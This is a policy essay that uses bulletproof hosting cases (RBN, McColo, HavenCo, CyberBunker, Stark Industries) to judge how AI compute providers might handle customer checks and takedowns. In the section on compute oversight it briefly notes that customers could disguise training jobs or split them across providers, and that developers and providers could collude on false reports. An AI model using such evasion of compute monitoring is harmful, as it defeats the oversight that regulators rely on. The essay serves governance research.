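# Bulletproof hosting as a precedent for AI compute providers that refuse customer checks or takedowns

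## What bulletproof hosting is, and what would be asked of AI compute providers

Bulletproof hosting providers rent servers and network connections to customers whom most hosting companies would drop, and keep them online when victims, security researchers or the police complain. The trade goes back to the mid-2000s, when a firm called Russian Business Network first drew worldwide attention to it, according to *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026), a market survey by the security company Intel 471. Customers use the servers to run fake bank pages, control networks of infected computers and publish files stolen from companies that will not pay a ransom.

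In 2023 researchers began proposing that compute providers, the companies that rent out the chips on which developers train and run AI models, should have a duty to find out who their customers are, monitor the largest jobs and cut off customers who break the rules. It is hard to know in advance whether companies that now check little would comply, or what would happen to those that refused. Hosting companies have faced a similar demand for almost twenty years, and some of them have made refusing it the service they sell.

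### What a hosted service depends on

Every online service, whether an honest shop or a criminal's control server, depends on several suppliers. The most basic is the operator of a building with electricity and cooling. A host may own the building, or it may rent space, power and a network connection there for its own machines, an arrangement called colocation. The building's operator can switch off the power, and the police can seize the machines. The owner of the servers can also shut down any of them, even if the customer renting it has paid.

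Servers need internet (IP) addresses, the numbers by which machines find each other. Regional registries distribute these in blocks to network operators, and many holders lease their blocks out through brokers. A broker can take a leased block back, though the loss seldom hurts for long: Arnold (2025), in *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, describes hosts that answer by leasing from another broker and giving their customers new addresses. (Arnold writes for Spamhaus, an organisation that compiles lists of abusive networks.)

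An IP address can be reached from the rest of the internet only if other networks carry traffic to it. A host buys that service from an upstream provider or exchanges traffic directly with other networks. Any of them can stop carrying the host's traffic, which network engineers call depeering. If they all stop, every customer of the host goes offline at once.

Providers also need a way to get paid. EFF, an American digital-rights group, counts payment processors among the services with "unique chokepoint capabilities" because many online businesses cannot function without them. A choke point is a supplier that a business needs and cannot easily replace. Card companies and payment services lose this power when buyer and seller both accept cryptocurrency.

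The last piece is the domain name, the readable address that a visitor types. A registrar sells it, a registry keeps the master list for each ending such as .com, and either can suspend the name. The server keeps running after a suspension, and its owner can attach another name to it. Many sites also use a content delivery network, a company whose machines sit between the visitor and the server. An article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, points out that such a company can truthfully say it does not host the content, but can still make a site unsustainable by withdrawing its protection.

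Many companies could therefore cut off a bulletproof host, but it is hard to find one that considers this its job. Arnold describes the answers investigators get. The data centre operator refers them to a colocation customer, who says it only looks after hardware for someone else. The hardware's owner says it rents out virtual machines and knows the tenant only by an email address and a cryptocurrency wallet. The upstream provider says it routes packets and that doing anything more would be censorship. Some of these answers are honest, but a host can split itself among several companies so that they all sound honest. Spamhaus also knows of cases in which a supplier disclosed a police request to the people running the operation.

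### Complicit, permissive and deceived providers

A bulletproof host is usually defined as one that intentionally enables abuse and helps its customers withstand takedowns (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019, *Platforms in Everything*). A takedown is the removal of content or the disconnection of a server, after a complaint or by legal force. A company that unknowingly rents a server to a fraudster and disconnects it on the first sound complaint does neither. A host can also do one without doing much of the other. MaxiDed, the host whose seized records Noroozian and colleagues analysed, sold servers for abuse but mostly left its customers to bear the loss when a supplier shut one down.

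Official definitions of bulletproof hosting emphasize that the host knows it is serving criminals. *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the FBI and agencies of five other countries, defines a bulletproof host as one that "knowingly and intentionally" markets and leases its infrastructure to cybercriminals. Such hosts do not respond in good faith to court orders or victims' complaints, and some demand burdensome paperwork before they will look at a takedown request.

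The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Bulletproof hosting providers* calls the word "bulletproof" "pure marketing", since these companies are as open to disruption as any other host. Kropotov, McArdle and Yarochkin report in *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting* that, in their experience, no criminal host serves every kind of crime. Each forbids something, depending on local law and on what its own suppliers will tolerate. So even these hosts have a use policy of a sort, meaning contract terms on what a customer may not do with the rented machines.

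Bulletproof hosting takes three forms, which appeared roughly in this order. Some hosts run their own network, and sometimes their own building, which makes them less dependent on others but concentrates the abuse where outsiders can see it. Resellers rent servers from many legitimate companies and rent them out again, which hides the abuse among those companies' ordinary traffic. A marketplace lets independent merchants offer such servers on its website, where each listing shows the kinds of abuse the merchant will allow. Most of the hosts that Spamhaus now tracks build their business on other companies' infrastructure. Arnold judges that owning a data centre, once a great asset, is increasingly a liability because moving out of one is slow and expensive.

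Resellers and marketplaces rely on ordinary companies, which are different from the bulletproof hosts they supply. A bulletproof host is a complicit provider, meaning that it knows what its customers do and shields them. A permissive provider does not court abusive customers, but it checks little and acts slowly on complaints. A deceived provider runs real checks, but a customer gets past them with a false name or a front company. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre both accept that upstream companies may not know whom they are supplying. A low price does not prove complicity. The technical report of the *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) observed that heavily abused hosts often sell very cheap servers, which attract both legitimate and malicious users, and that offshore resellers claim to use the machines of some of these hosts.

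Outsiders struggle to tell these companies apart. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (Noroozian, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016), which aimed to identify the worst Dutch hosts for the country's police, separates how much abuse a host has from how long that abuse stays up. The amount depends partly on the host's size and on what attackers choose. How long the abuse stays up is a better sign of the host's attitude. Vigilant hosts often remove malicious content within hours, others respond slowly and selectively, and bulletproof hosts seem to ignore every notice. A company can also change category without changing its behaviour. If a customer deceived a host in January and the host has left many complaints unanswered by June, it is permissive at best.

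For AI, permissive providers probably matter more than criminal ones, because a developer who wants to avoid scrutiny needs only a company that has enough chips and asks its customers few questions.

### What compute providers rent out

An AI model today consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the parameters by adjusting them step by step as a computer works through an enormous body of data. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model further, with much less data. Inference is running the model to answer questions or carry out tasks. All of this happens on accelerators, which are chips (mostly GPUs) that do many simple calculations in parallel. A server holds several accelerators, and fast links join servers into a cluster.

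Training a frontier AI model requires computing on a much larger scale than web hosting does. The amount of computing in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed achieved, and the length of the run. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Based on figures in *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a run of that size would occupy tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 chips for about three months. Fine-tuning a model or running a single copy takes far less computing. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published.

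Companies rent out this capacity in several ways. Large clouds such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offer AI clusters alongside many other computing services. Specialised GPU clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda concentrate on accelerators. Colocation companies supply the building, power and network connection, and customers bring their own chips.

Providers can see more in some of these arrangements than in others. A cloud company knows which chips a customer has and for how many hours, because it bills for them, and it can usually measure how heavily they are used and how they communicate. Even when it rents out a whole machine with none of its own software on it, it still controls the network. A colocation company may see little beyond electricity use and traffic at the edge of the customer's racks. Some AI developers own their data centres, so there is no separate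 provider to check them. Heim and colleagues see a similar lack of independent checking where developer and provider are close partners, since both gain from fast progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports.

### What a compute provider would be asked to do

The most detailed early proposal, Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), borrows from banking. A customer seeking computing power above a threshold would supply proof of incorporation and the names of its directors and beneficial owners (the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it). The provider would check these against government registries, ask in general terms what the computing is for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer rents it to. This last check matters because much of bulletproof hosting runs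 through resellers.

The provider would then keep records and monitor usage at a coarse level. For example, it would check whether a customer who said it would run a model is using the machines in the pattern of a training run, or whether a small contract has grown past the threshold. It would report customers who match a government-defined high-risk profile, and Heim and colleagues add that regulators might require a report of every very large training run. Finally, the provider would enforce the law and its own use policy. It could refuse access until the customer shows that it has notified the government, reduce the number of chips, stop one job or close the account.

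Most of this is already familiar in hosting. CISA urges internet providers to set up know-your-customer checks against bulletproof hosts, with authenticated proof of identity, company details and a one-cent payment to confirm a bank account. The two fields differ more in how a provider would learn that something is wrong. A phishing page has to be visible to its victims, so somebody can complain about it. Providers will seldom receive complaints about a large training run, because it exchanges little data with the outside world while it lasts and has no victims yet. Quite possibly, nobody but the provider will be in a position to check.

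### Three questions for the evidence

What permissive compute providers would do is too broad to answer as a single question. It divides into three narrower questions, and different kinds of evidence are relevant to each.

Compute providers may be reluctant to check customers, because checks cost money and may drive customers to a competitor, and because cloud companies take pride in not looking at what their customers do. Banking gives some reason for pessimism. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, and so did customers' efforts to evade it. But self-interest can also lead companies to vet customers. Arnold notes that some address brokers greatly improved their vetting after waves of fraudulent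 sign-ups. A company that rents out expensive chips has reason to check whether a customer will pay, though this would not necessarily identify the customers a government would want stopped.

A provider willing to check its customers may not be able to get the information it needs. Heim and colleagues consider identity checks feasible for the few customers who rent at very large scale, provided the process is rigorous, but warn that customers can falsify much of what providers routinely collect. They think providers can probably recognise large training runs from data they mostly hold already. In one laboratory study, software distinguished between AI jobs using ten different model designs with 95 percent accuracy. This is encouraging, but the method is some way from practical use. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware, and an error rate of 5 percent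 may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers who are hiding something could also disguise a job, which would make it less efficient, or divide it among several providers. The provider cannot normally tell which model a customer is running, or on what data, without reading the customer's code.

Egan and Heim concede that some existing models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons without needing massive amounts of computing. Their scheme's threshold would miss these models. Providers would also find it much harder to check the relevant customers, who are no longer few or conspicuous.

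The history of bulletproof hosting is richest on what happens to providers that refuse customer checks or takedowns. Intel 471 expects the lasting effect of police action to depend on whether authorities can also disrupt upstream hosting, domain registration, payments and trusted intermediaries. When one long-running host faltered in 2026, some of its customers' sites turned up at large, well-known companies, which Intel 471 does not accuse of knowingly taking part. Pressure on a provider that refuses may therefore lead its customers to deceive another provider instead.

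AI compute providers depend on different suppliers than websites do. A training cluster can do without a domain name and needs few public IP addresses, so withdrawing these would do little to stop it, though it works against a website. The cluster does need a lot of electricity, a suitable building and advanced chips, whose supply the United States and its allies controlled when Heim and colleagues wrote. They suggest giving a country access to those chips only if it adopts oversight of its compute providers, but acknowledge that this could damage the American chip industry. The condition would also not affect chips that a provider already has.

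## Case histories: hosts that were cut off or raided, 2007 to 2021

There is enough evidence to trace four hosts from their rise to their end. Other networks disconnected the Russian Business Network in 2007 and McColo in 2008, and German police raided CyberBunker in 2019. HavenCo, which opened in 2000, is included because it offered customers protection from the law and failed even though no government closed it.

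### The Russian Business Network

The Russian Business Network (RBN) was an internet provider and web host in St. Petersburg. Sachs (2007), in *Russian Business Network*, called it a "virtual safe house" for criminals involved in malicious software, phishing and child pornography. iTnews' *Is this the end of the Russian Business Network?* repeats security researchers' estimate that RBN hosted two of every three malicious attacks on the web. This estimate is probably better treated as a sign of RBN's reputation than as a measurement.

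In October 2007 the Washington Post published a series of articles about the Russian Business Network (RBN). Within a month, several of RBN's main upstream providers had dropped it and it had given up most of its internet addresses, according to a post from the newspaper's blog reproduced in Computer Crime Research Center's *Most sophisticated cyber criminal networks* (2007). Shadowserver Foundation's *AS40989 RBN AS RBusiness Network* (2019) reports that RBN's main networks disappeared at about 21:00 UTC on 6 November. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro noticed about six hours later, and researchers warned in Dark Reading's *Russian Business Network Disappears* (2007) that this was not the end of RBN.

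A government other than Russia's was behind at least one of the disconnections. RBN routed traffic through a London data centre of the telecoms company Tiscali, which cut the connection at the prompting of Britain's Serious Organised Crime Agency, according to Don Jackson, a researcher at the security firm SecureWorks. His account, in ASIS International's *Russian Cybercrooks Adopt Lower Profile* (2008), is also the fullest on what RBN did next. He said an insider had given RBN two days' notice, and that it soon came back on a block of addresses in a Chinese network.

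RBN's second base, in China, lasted only a couple of days. In SC Media's *Russian Business Network disappears again after move to China*, Matthew Richard of the security firm iDefense said RBN had vanished from there on the Thursday of the same week. He doubted that it had shut itself down, because customers had been using the network the evening before.

RBN may never have been in China. Spamhaus (2007) traced its new addresses to the same upstream network as the old ones and found that they came from RIPE, the registry for Europe. It concluded that only the company names and contact details were Chinese. This is better evidence than the press reports, because Spamhaus checked where the addresses came from and how traffic reached them. RIPE assured Spamhaus that it had followed its own rules when it allocated these addresses to a notorious host under another name.

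Three days after the shutdown, Virus Bulletin's *Russian Business Network leaves Russia* (2007) reported that many of the customers' operations were running from China, and others from Turkey and Taiwan, though some of these sightings may rest on the same false names. Jackson traced RBN itself to servers in Turkey, Saudi Arabia and India, and ASIS International adds that Russian authorities eventually intervened in St. Petersburg too. RBN's network had gone offline before, but Shadowserver Foundation judged this absence the longest so far and probably the last. However, the researchers were counting addresses and networks, so their accounts cannot show whether RBN's customers committed fewer crimes.

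### McColo

McColo, a server hosting company in California, lost its internet connection a year later, and outsiders could measure the effect. Some of its customers ran the control servers of botnets, which are networks of infected computers that send spam or attack other machines on command. Others hosted fake pharmacies and images of child sexual abuse. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) reports that complaints to McColo had achieved little. Its two connectivity providers, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, withdrew their services after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation into McColo's failure to police its customers.

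The host's connection went down at 1:30 p.m. Pacific time on 11 November 2008. Computerworld's *Spam plummets after hosting service shuttered* (2008) reported that IronPort, a messaging security company, saw spam fall by more than 40 percent. The computers in six major botnets were still infected, but they had lost contact with their controllers and could no longer receive instructions on what to send.

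Estimates of the fall in spam ranged from 5 to 90 percent, according to Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust*, which gives its own figure of about 60 percent for raw delivery attempts. Spamhaus suspects that the low figures came from companies that counted spam only after their blocklists (lists of addresses from which they refuse mail) had removed most of what botnets send. Counts made at that point would have missed much of the fall.

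Clayton's data support this explanation. He examined seven weeks of email arriving at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate mail stayed fairly constant, at 1.1 to 1.6 million messages on most weekdays, so the drop in spam was not part of a general fall in traffic. Spam rejected because of the sender's address fell by a larger percentage than spam as a whole. The provider counted mail to non-existent addresses for only a few customers. Those messages had reached 900,000 on some days before the disconnection and fell to about 50,000 a day afterwards. The reported fall of 60 percent or more therefore seems about right for spam sent, though many recipients would have noticed a smaller drop.

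Schneier predicted in *Most Spam Came from a Single Web Hosting Firm* that the fall in spam would not last, quoting IronPort's product manager, who expected spam to recover in about a week. On the weekend after the shutdown, McColo reconnected to the internet through another carrier, Telia, and the bots began sending spam again. Telia cut the connection within hours.

Most of the botnets' owners then found other hosts. eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* quotes Matt Sergeant of the security company MessageLabs, who reported that Asprox and Rustock were running again from new control servers and that Mega-D was growing again. Cutwail had stayed active throughout, and its owners seemed to have used the other botnets' absence to send more spam. But Srizbi, which had once sent half of all spam, was defunct. Sergeant attributed the delay to the time the owners needed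 to find a new provider and bandwidth.

Spam took four months to return to its old level after the McColo shutdown. *Spam levels recover* (Virus Bulletin, 2009) cites Google figures showing that the seven-day average for the second half of March 2009 equalled the level before the shutdown. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (DiBenedetto, Massey and colleagues, 2009) also reports that the volume recovered completely, although 87 percent of the regions that sent spam had sent less for a time.

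The world received far less spam for four months, which is much longer than a week. Depeering was also easy, since two companies did it in one afternoon without going to court. But when a single carrier connected McColo, probably without knowing much about it, the botnets revived for as long as the route lasted. Depeering also leaves the servers and their owners in place.

### HavenCo

HavenCo's founders hoped to avoid government pressure by setting up outside every country. They chose Sealand, a concrete Second World War anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate broadcaster, had occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a sovereign principality. Grimmelmann (2012) tells the story in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, using company papers, government files and the founders' later talks.

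Sealand's claim to sovereignty was weak. In 1968 a British court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform lay outside British waters, which then ended three miles from the shore. The judge decided only that Parliament had not extended the Firearms Act that far, and accepted that it could do so, but Bates's supporters took the ruling as recognition. Britain widened its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987, thirteen years before HavenCo arrived.

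Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, two American programmers, planned to fill one of the platform's legs with servers and rent them to companies that wanted their data out of reach of foreign courts. Their use policy banned spam, hacking and child pornography, and they expected a typical customer to be a company worried about subpoenas. They predicted that revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year, and hoped for a stock market listing valuing HavenCo at $500 million.

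HavenCo attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites, and the leg of the Sealand platform never filled with servers. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and the company providing service through it later went bankrupt, which caused a two-month outage. HavenCo's satellite link carried 128 kilobits per second, about as much as a good home connection at the time. Lackey estimated that colocation on Sealand cost ten times as much as on land.

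Poor service explains only part of this. Grimmelmann argues that few customers had a use for what HavenCo sold. Moving data offshore does not help a company with offices and staff on land, because a court can order the company to produce the data and punish its managers if they refuse. Gambling firms that approached HavenCo had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and they then usually rented servers there too. Lackey concluded that sovereignty was worth little without banks. Other customers could find a country whose laws suited them. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client that HavenCo confirmed publicly, later used a host in Arkansas. Professional criminals did not need a haven either, since they could rent servers with stolen credit cards or take over other people's computers.

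HavenCo then found that it had no protection from its landlord. In 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur proposed to stream films from Sealand. The Bates family refused, fearing that the United States would press Britain to act against them. Lackey, who had already been adding services without telling the family, began to leave. In November Sealand agreed to take over the company and repay its debts. Lackey said that the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept the servers and still owed him $220,000. Michael Bates, Roy's son, disputes this and says he too put a great deal into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. Lackey had no independent court where he could take the dispute. The new management adopted much stricter terms, including a ban on copyright infringement, and the website went offline in 2008.

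Grimmelmann argues that HavenCo suffered from too little law, because it depended on property rights and contracts that nobody could enforce on Sealand. Other scholars had treated its failure as a victory for national governments, which could put pressure on banks and network providers. Grimmelmann finds this explanation incomplete, since the collapse of the dot-com boom did more to cut Sealand's links than any government did.

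His argument about customers applies to AI better than the rest of HavenCo's history does. An AI developer that sells its product in large markets and employs people there cannot escape those countries' rules by renting chips in a place that has none. A haven would suit a developer that has nothing to lose in such countries, or one whose own government protects it. HavenCo is much weaker evidence on whether a real state could be a haven for AI computing, because a state can offer power stations, cables and courts that Sealand never had.

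### CyberBunker

CyberBunker's founder began in about 2000 in a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. After a fire there, the authorities found an ecstasy laboratory. With Dutch investigators now scrutinizing him, the founder looked for a similar site in Germany. In June 2013 a Dutch foundation that he chaired bought a 13-hectare site from the German state, including a bunker with more than 300 rooms on five underground floors. These details come from the appeal judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice, BGH (2023). It is a far better source than most on how a bulletproof host works because it draws on seized servers and the confession of the operation's second-in-command.

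The operators promised a "stay online policy, no matter what!" and would host anything except child pornography and terrorism, though some customers distributed child pornography anyway. Customers needed only an email address, not a name or a contract. They paid more than 90 percent of the rent in Bitcoin and got a discount for paying anonymously. The operators said on their website that they did not know who their customers were and had no interest in finding out. They registered most of their internet addresses to a Dutch shell company so that police who looked up an address would find the wrong host.

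CyberBunker had addresses for abuse reports, which made it look respectable. The operators left about 80 percent of the reports unread and usually ignored the rest. Sometimes they replied under a false name, saying the abuse would stop. They then told the customer about the complaint, repeated their promise to keep the server online and offered a new internet address or a paid "stealth service". They answered police requests late or not at all. In one case they destroyed a hard disk after the police asked about it.

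In a few cases the operators switched off a server after repeated complaints. The BGH found that they did this only to stop their upstream provider from blocking their addresses or disconnecting the whole bunker. The threat of disconnection therefore influenced operators who ignored the police, but it only led them to drop an occasional customer.

German police raided the CyberBunker site on 26 September 2019, with 600 armed officers according to *CyberBunker 2.0* (Kopp, Strehle and Hohlfeld, 2021). The trial of eight operators opened in October 2020 (Boehmert & Boehmert, *The "Cyberbunker", hosting providers and the e-commerce directive*, 2020). In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted all eight of membership in a criminal organisation. The founder was sentenced to five years and nine months in prison. Six others received prison terms ranging from two years and four months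 to four years and three months, and the last received a suspended sentence of one year.

The same court acquitted them of aiding the crimes that customers had committed using the servers. Prosecutors had charged them with aiding several hundred thousand offences, mostly drug sales on a single darknet market, where sellers took about €41 million between 2016 and 2019. The prosecutors appealed against the acquittals, and in September 2023 the BGH rejected that part of their appeal.

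#### What the operators had to know

Under German law, aiding a crime requires an intention to help with that particular crime. The helper need not know details such as the date or the victim, but he has to recognise the crime's essential features, above all what kind of wrong it is, or at least foresee and accept a crime of that kind. The CyberBunker operators knew that most of their customers were breaking the law and did not care how. The BGH held that this general willingness to help with any crime was too vague to count as an intention to help with a particular one.

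The timing of what the operators knew also counted in their favour. According to Safferling (2023), *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz im Cyberbunker-Fall*, they heard of specific crimes only afterwards, through abuse reports or investigators. On 26 August 2014, the founder learned that one customer was running a cannabis market, but the court had established sales there only up to two days earlier. Most of the defendants learned about the large drug market only after servers were seized in May 2019, when the market had already ended. Continuing to host a customer after such a discovery could be a crime, but it did not make the operators' earlier help criminal.

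The conviction for membership rested on the "stay online" promise. Renting servers to strangers did not by itself make the group criminal, because its members did not know of specific crimes. But their business model also committed them to keep hosting a customer after learning of a specific crime, and to help that customer avoid the authorities. Doing so would be knowingly aiding the crime. The prosecutors therefore had to prove that each defendant knew of this plan and worked for the group, but did not have to link each one to a particular crime. The founder's partner, who kept the books, was convicted although the court could not establish that she had ever known of a specific offence.

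German law also requires members of a criminal organisation to share an interest beyond each person's wish to make money. The court found that the operators' aim of providing internet access free from state control met this requirement. The founder accepted only people who approved of that aim, and several of them lived on the site.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) held that the CyberBunker defendants could not rely on the rule, based on a European Union directive, that a host is not liable for customers' content it does not know about. The court reasoned that the rule protects neutral, passive storage, while CyberBunker sold concealment along with its servers. Its second reason was that the group planned to keep hosting content even after learning about it.

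A merely permissive provider would be much harder to convict on this reasoning. If it doesn't look at what it hosts, promises no protection and seeks only profit, it may lack both the specific knowledge needed for aiding and the shared purpose needed for a criminal organisation. The judges declined to relax the test for crimes on the internet and left any such change to the legislature, which had already created a separate offence of running criminal trading platforms in 2021. A legal duty to check customers would also avoid the difficulty, because the authorities would only have to prove that the provider had failed to check.

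#### What the raid achieved

The raid ended CyberBunker, and the Trier court confiscated the land, but the effect on customers was much smaller. By the time of the verdict, prosecutors had opened 227 follow-up cases against customers and dropped most of them because they could not identify the people involved. CyberBunker's refusal to ask for names still protected its customers after the police seized its machines. The senior prosecutor Jörg Angerer gave the case figures in a newspaper report that Dissent (2021) reproduces in *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany*.

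Some customers had never depended much on CyberBunker. The operators of one illegal trading forum changed hosts regularly, sometimes daily, and used the bunker for only part of the time the forum was online. CyberBunker's business was also fairly small. The court could trace about €1 million in rental income between January 2014 and July 2018. The large drug market paid at most €3,735 a month in rent while its operators earned at least €100,000 a month in commission, so they could easily have afforded a more expensive host.

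On appeal, the BGH rejected the Trier court's calculation that 83.86 percent of CyberBunker's customers used their servers for crime, because the lower court had counted servers rather than customers, and only on the day of the raid. The BGH still accepted that criminals had used the great majority of the rented space throughout.

### How the cases compare

| Host | What it lost | Who acted | Hold on its site | What followed |
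|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian Business Network | Network connections, 2007 | Upstream providers, one at the prompting of a British police agency | Not the point of attack | The company probably never returned; many customers reappeared within days |
| McColo | Network connections, 2008 | Two upstream providers, after a newspaper investigation | Not the point of attack | Spam took four months to recover |
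| HavenCo | Control of its servers, 2002 | The family that ruled Sealand | Tenant | The business dwindled and its website closed in 2008 |
| CyberBunker | Building, machines and staff, 2019 | German police | Owner, through a foundation | The host closed; most customers remained unidentified |

Depeering was faster than the raid, but it could be reversed. Networks cut McColo off in an afternoon, and most of its customers then rented from other hosts. German police raided CyberBunker more than six years after it had bought its site, and the raid shut it down permanently.

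CyberBunker owned its site, so no landlord could do to it what the Bates family did to HavenCo. But it could not move an underground data centre when the police began investigating, and it still needed someone else's network. Its upstream providers could have cut it off, but apparently they never fully did. Kopp and colleagues, whose study is mainly about CyberBunker's traffic, found that it kept the same upstream networks from June 2013 until the raid.

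Depeering did not require help from the state where the host was based. A British agency could reach a Russian host because part of its traffic passed through London. McColo was in a country with capable police and courts, but complaints about it had no effect until two private companies disconnected it. A raid does require the local state's help. CyberBunker's founder moved when Dutch investigators took an interest in him, and he operated from his new site for another six years before it was raided. The same raid probably could not have taken place in Russia in 2007. No one used sanctions in any of these cases, though governments later turned to them against hosts they could not raid.

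All four hosts are well known because they were cut off or raided. Newspaper investigations, raids and trials produce documents, while a host that keeps ignoring complaints undisturbed produces very few. The cases are therefore good evidence of what disconnection or a raid can do, but not of how often either happens to hosts that refuse takedowns. Estimating that would require knowing how many hosts refused in the same years and kept operating. Because the cases leave those hosts out, they probably make enforcement look more likely and quicker than it was. Even CyberBunker operated for almost two decades in two countries, and it moved to Germany only after a fire had exposed a drug laboratory.

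The record also overrepresents hosts that drew attention to themselves. HavenCo launched with a cover story in Wired, and CyberBunker advertised itself as a "bullet proof datacenter". A compute provider that simply asks few questions would have no reason to seek publicity, so outsiders would have much less evidence about it.

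## Case histories: hosts that changed names and countries after sanctions, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union imposed sanctions on several bulletproof hosts, most of them Russian. A government that sanctions a company puts it on a public list, freezes its assets within the government's reach, and forbids people and businesses there to supply it. The government can do this without first finding a server or winning a trial, so it can sanction a host it could not raid. But the host goes offline only if its suppliers obey or the police follow up, and it may try to avoid both by carrying on under another name through a front company.

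### Stark Industries

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, registered Stark Industries Solutions in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025), the most detailed account of the company, describes it as little more than a shopfront for the brothers' other company, PQ.Hosting. Ivan Neculiti called Stark a "white label" brand under which resellers could offer PQ.Hosting's servers. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that overloads websites with traffic, soon relied heavily on Stark for its attacks, as did FIN7, a criminal group mainly after money.

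Stark was less openly criminal than CyberBunker. PQ.Hosting published contact addresses for complaints and police requests. Its registry entry included a note that emails reporting abuse would be "forwarded directly on to our client for handling". Honest hosts also forward complaints, so the note proves little by itself. Recorded Future counts Stark among "threat activity enablers", a broad category that includes companies that answer some complaints so they can deny complicity.

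On 20 May 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers for helping Russian state-backed groups carry out cyberattacks and spread disinformation. According to Recorded Future, the EU mentioned PQ.Hosting several times in its reasons but did not sanction it. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, reports that the EU did sanction PQ.Hosting, but Recorded Future is probably right because it describes each entry on the list in detail. Recorded Future thinks the omission may have been a critical gap, because the brothers could move Stark's assets through an unsanctioned company.

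#### How the business changed hands

Recorded Future reconstructed most of the changes from the records of RIPE, Europe's address registry.

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Days from the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 18 February | UFO Hosting registers as a company in Russia | 91 before |
| 13 April | UFO Hosting receives most of the address blocks it gets from Stark | 37 before |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports a leaked EU list naming the brothers | 12 before |
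| 13 May | A new registry entry appears for PQ Hosting Plus, which takes over Stark's network within three days | 7 before |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark and the brothers | 0 |
| 28 May | A registry entry appears for WorkTitans, a Dutch company | 8 after |
| 29 May | PQ.Hosting announces that it has ceased to exist and that THE.Hosting has all its assets | 9 after |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has its own network number | 35 after |

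The leak can explain the May changes but not the April ones. Recorded Future infers that Stark probably expected sanctions by April. Moving Russian customers to a Russian company might also have had an ordinary business reason, but UFO Hosting hardly looks independent, since every address block it held in its own name had come from Stark.

WorkTitans, the company behind THE.Hosting, was an odd buyer for a hosting business. It presented itself as a recruitment firm, but the vacancy search on its website did not work. THE.Hosting named WorkTitans in its terms of use, then removed the name within a month.

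#### How researchers linked the two

Researchers had to show that WorkTitans was running Stark's old service and had not just bought second-hand IP addresses. RIPE keeps a history of each address block, so Recorded Future could follow blocks from Stark to PQ Hosting Plus and then to WorkTitans. RIPE also records which account may change each entry. The accounts for PQ Hosting Plus, UFO Hosting and WorkTitans shared one private email address, which Recorded Future traced to a Russian network operator who had used it in 2020 to submit nominations for RIPE's board. This is good evidence that one person administered all three companies' IP addresses. It is weaker evidence of common ownership, because he also has ties to a business that handles RIPE registrations for other hosts, and an agent managing several clients' registrations would produce the same records.

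GreyNoise, a company that records who is scanning the internet for weak points, found that scanning from Stark's old network fell sharply in late October 2025 and had almost stopped by 10 November. Scanning from WorkTitans' network had been growing since late August. GreyNoise classified the two networks' activity in virtually the same way. On the old network it had seen 35 VPN services, which relay users' traffic to hide where it comes from. Of these, 24 also appeared on the new network, along with nine others.

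GreyNoise also compared technical details of the connections that vary with the sender's hardware and operating system. The two sets of details overlapped but were not identical. Even a perfect match would not have proved that any particular server had changed owners, because servers of the same model running the same software look alike from outside. But GreyNoise's data do support the conclusion that many of the same customers were doing the same things on a network with a new owner.

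The best evidence that the hardware was the same is the companies' own statements. PQ.Hosting announced that it had transferred all its infrastructure to THE.Hosting. The founder of MIRhosting, the Dutch provider that connected WorkTitans to the internet, later said that WorkTitans had taken over the hardware and the customers.

#### The arrests and the charge

The EU did not sanction MIRhosting, which had been one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. KrebsOnSecurity drew attention to this in September 2025, a month after Recorded Future published its findings about WorkTitans. On 18 May 2026, almost a year after the sanctions, FIOD, the Dutch financial crime service, arrested two men, one aged 57 and living in Amsterdam, the other aged 39 and living in The Hague. It searched three business premises and seized more than 800 servers from data centres in Dronten and Schiphol-Rijk.

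FIOD announced the arrests on 22 May without naming the men or their companies. KrebsOnSecurity identifies them as Youssef Zinad of WorkTitans and Andrey Nesterenko, who runs MIRhosting. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* quotes FIOD as saying that "a significant part of the technical infrastructure" went to a newly established Dutch company around the time of the sanctions. FIOD believes this company was a front for the sanctioned parties and that the other man's firm kept its servers online. It also suspects the men of providing infrastructure for cyberattacks, including attacks on Denmark's municipal elections in November 2025, according to NL Times' *Two arrested for facilitating pro-Russia cyberattacks, violating EU sanctions* (2026).

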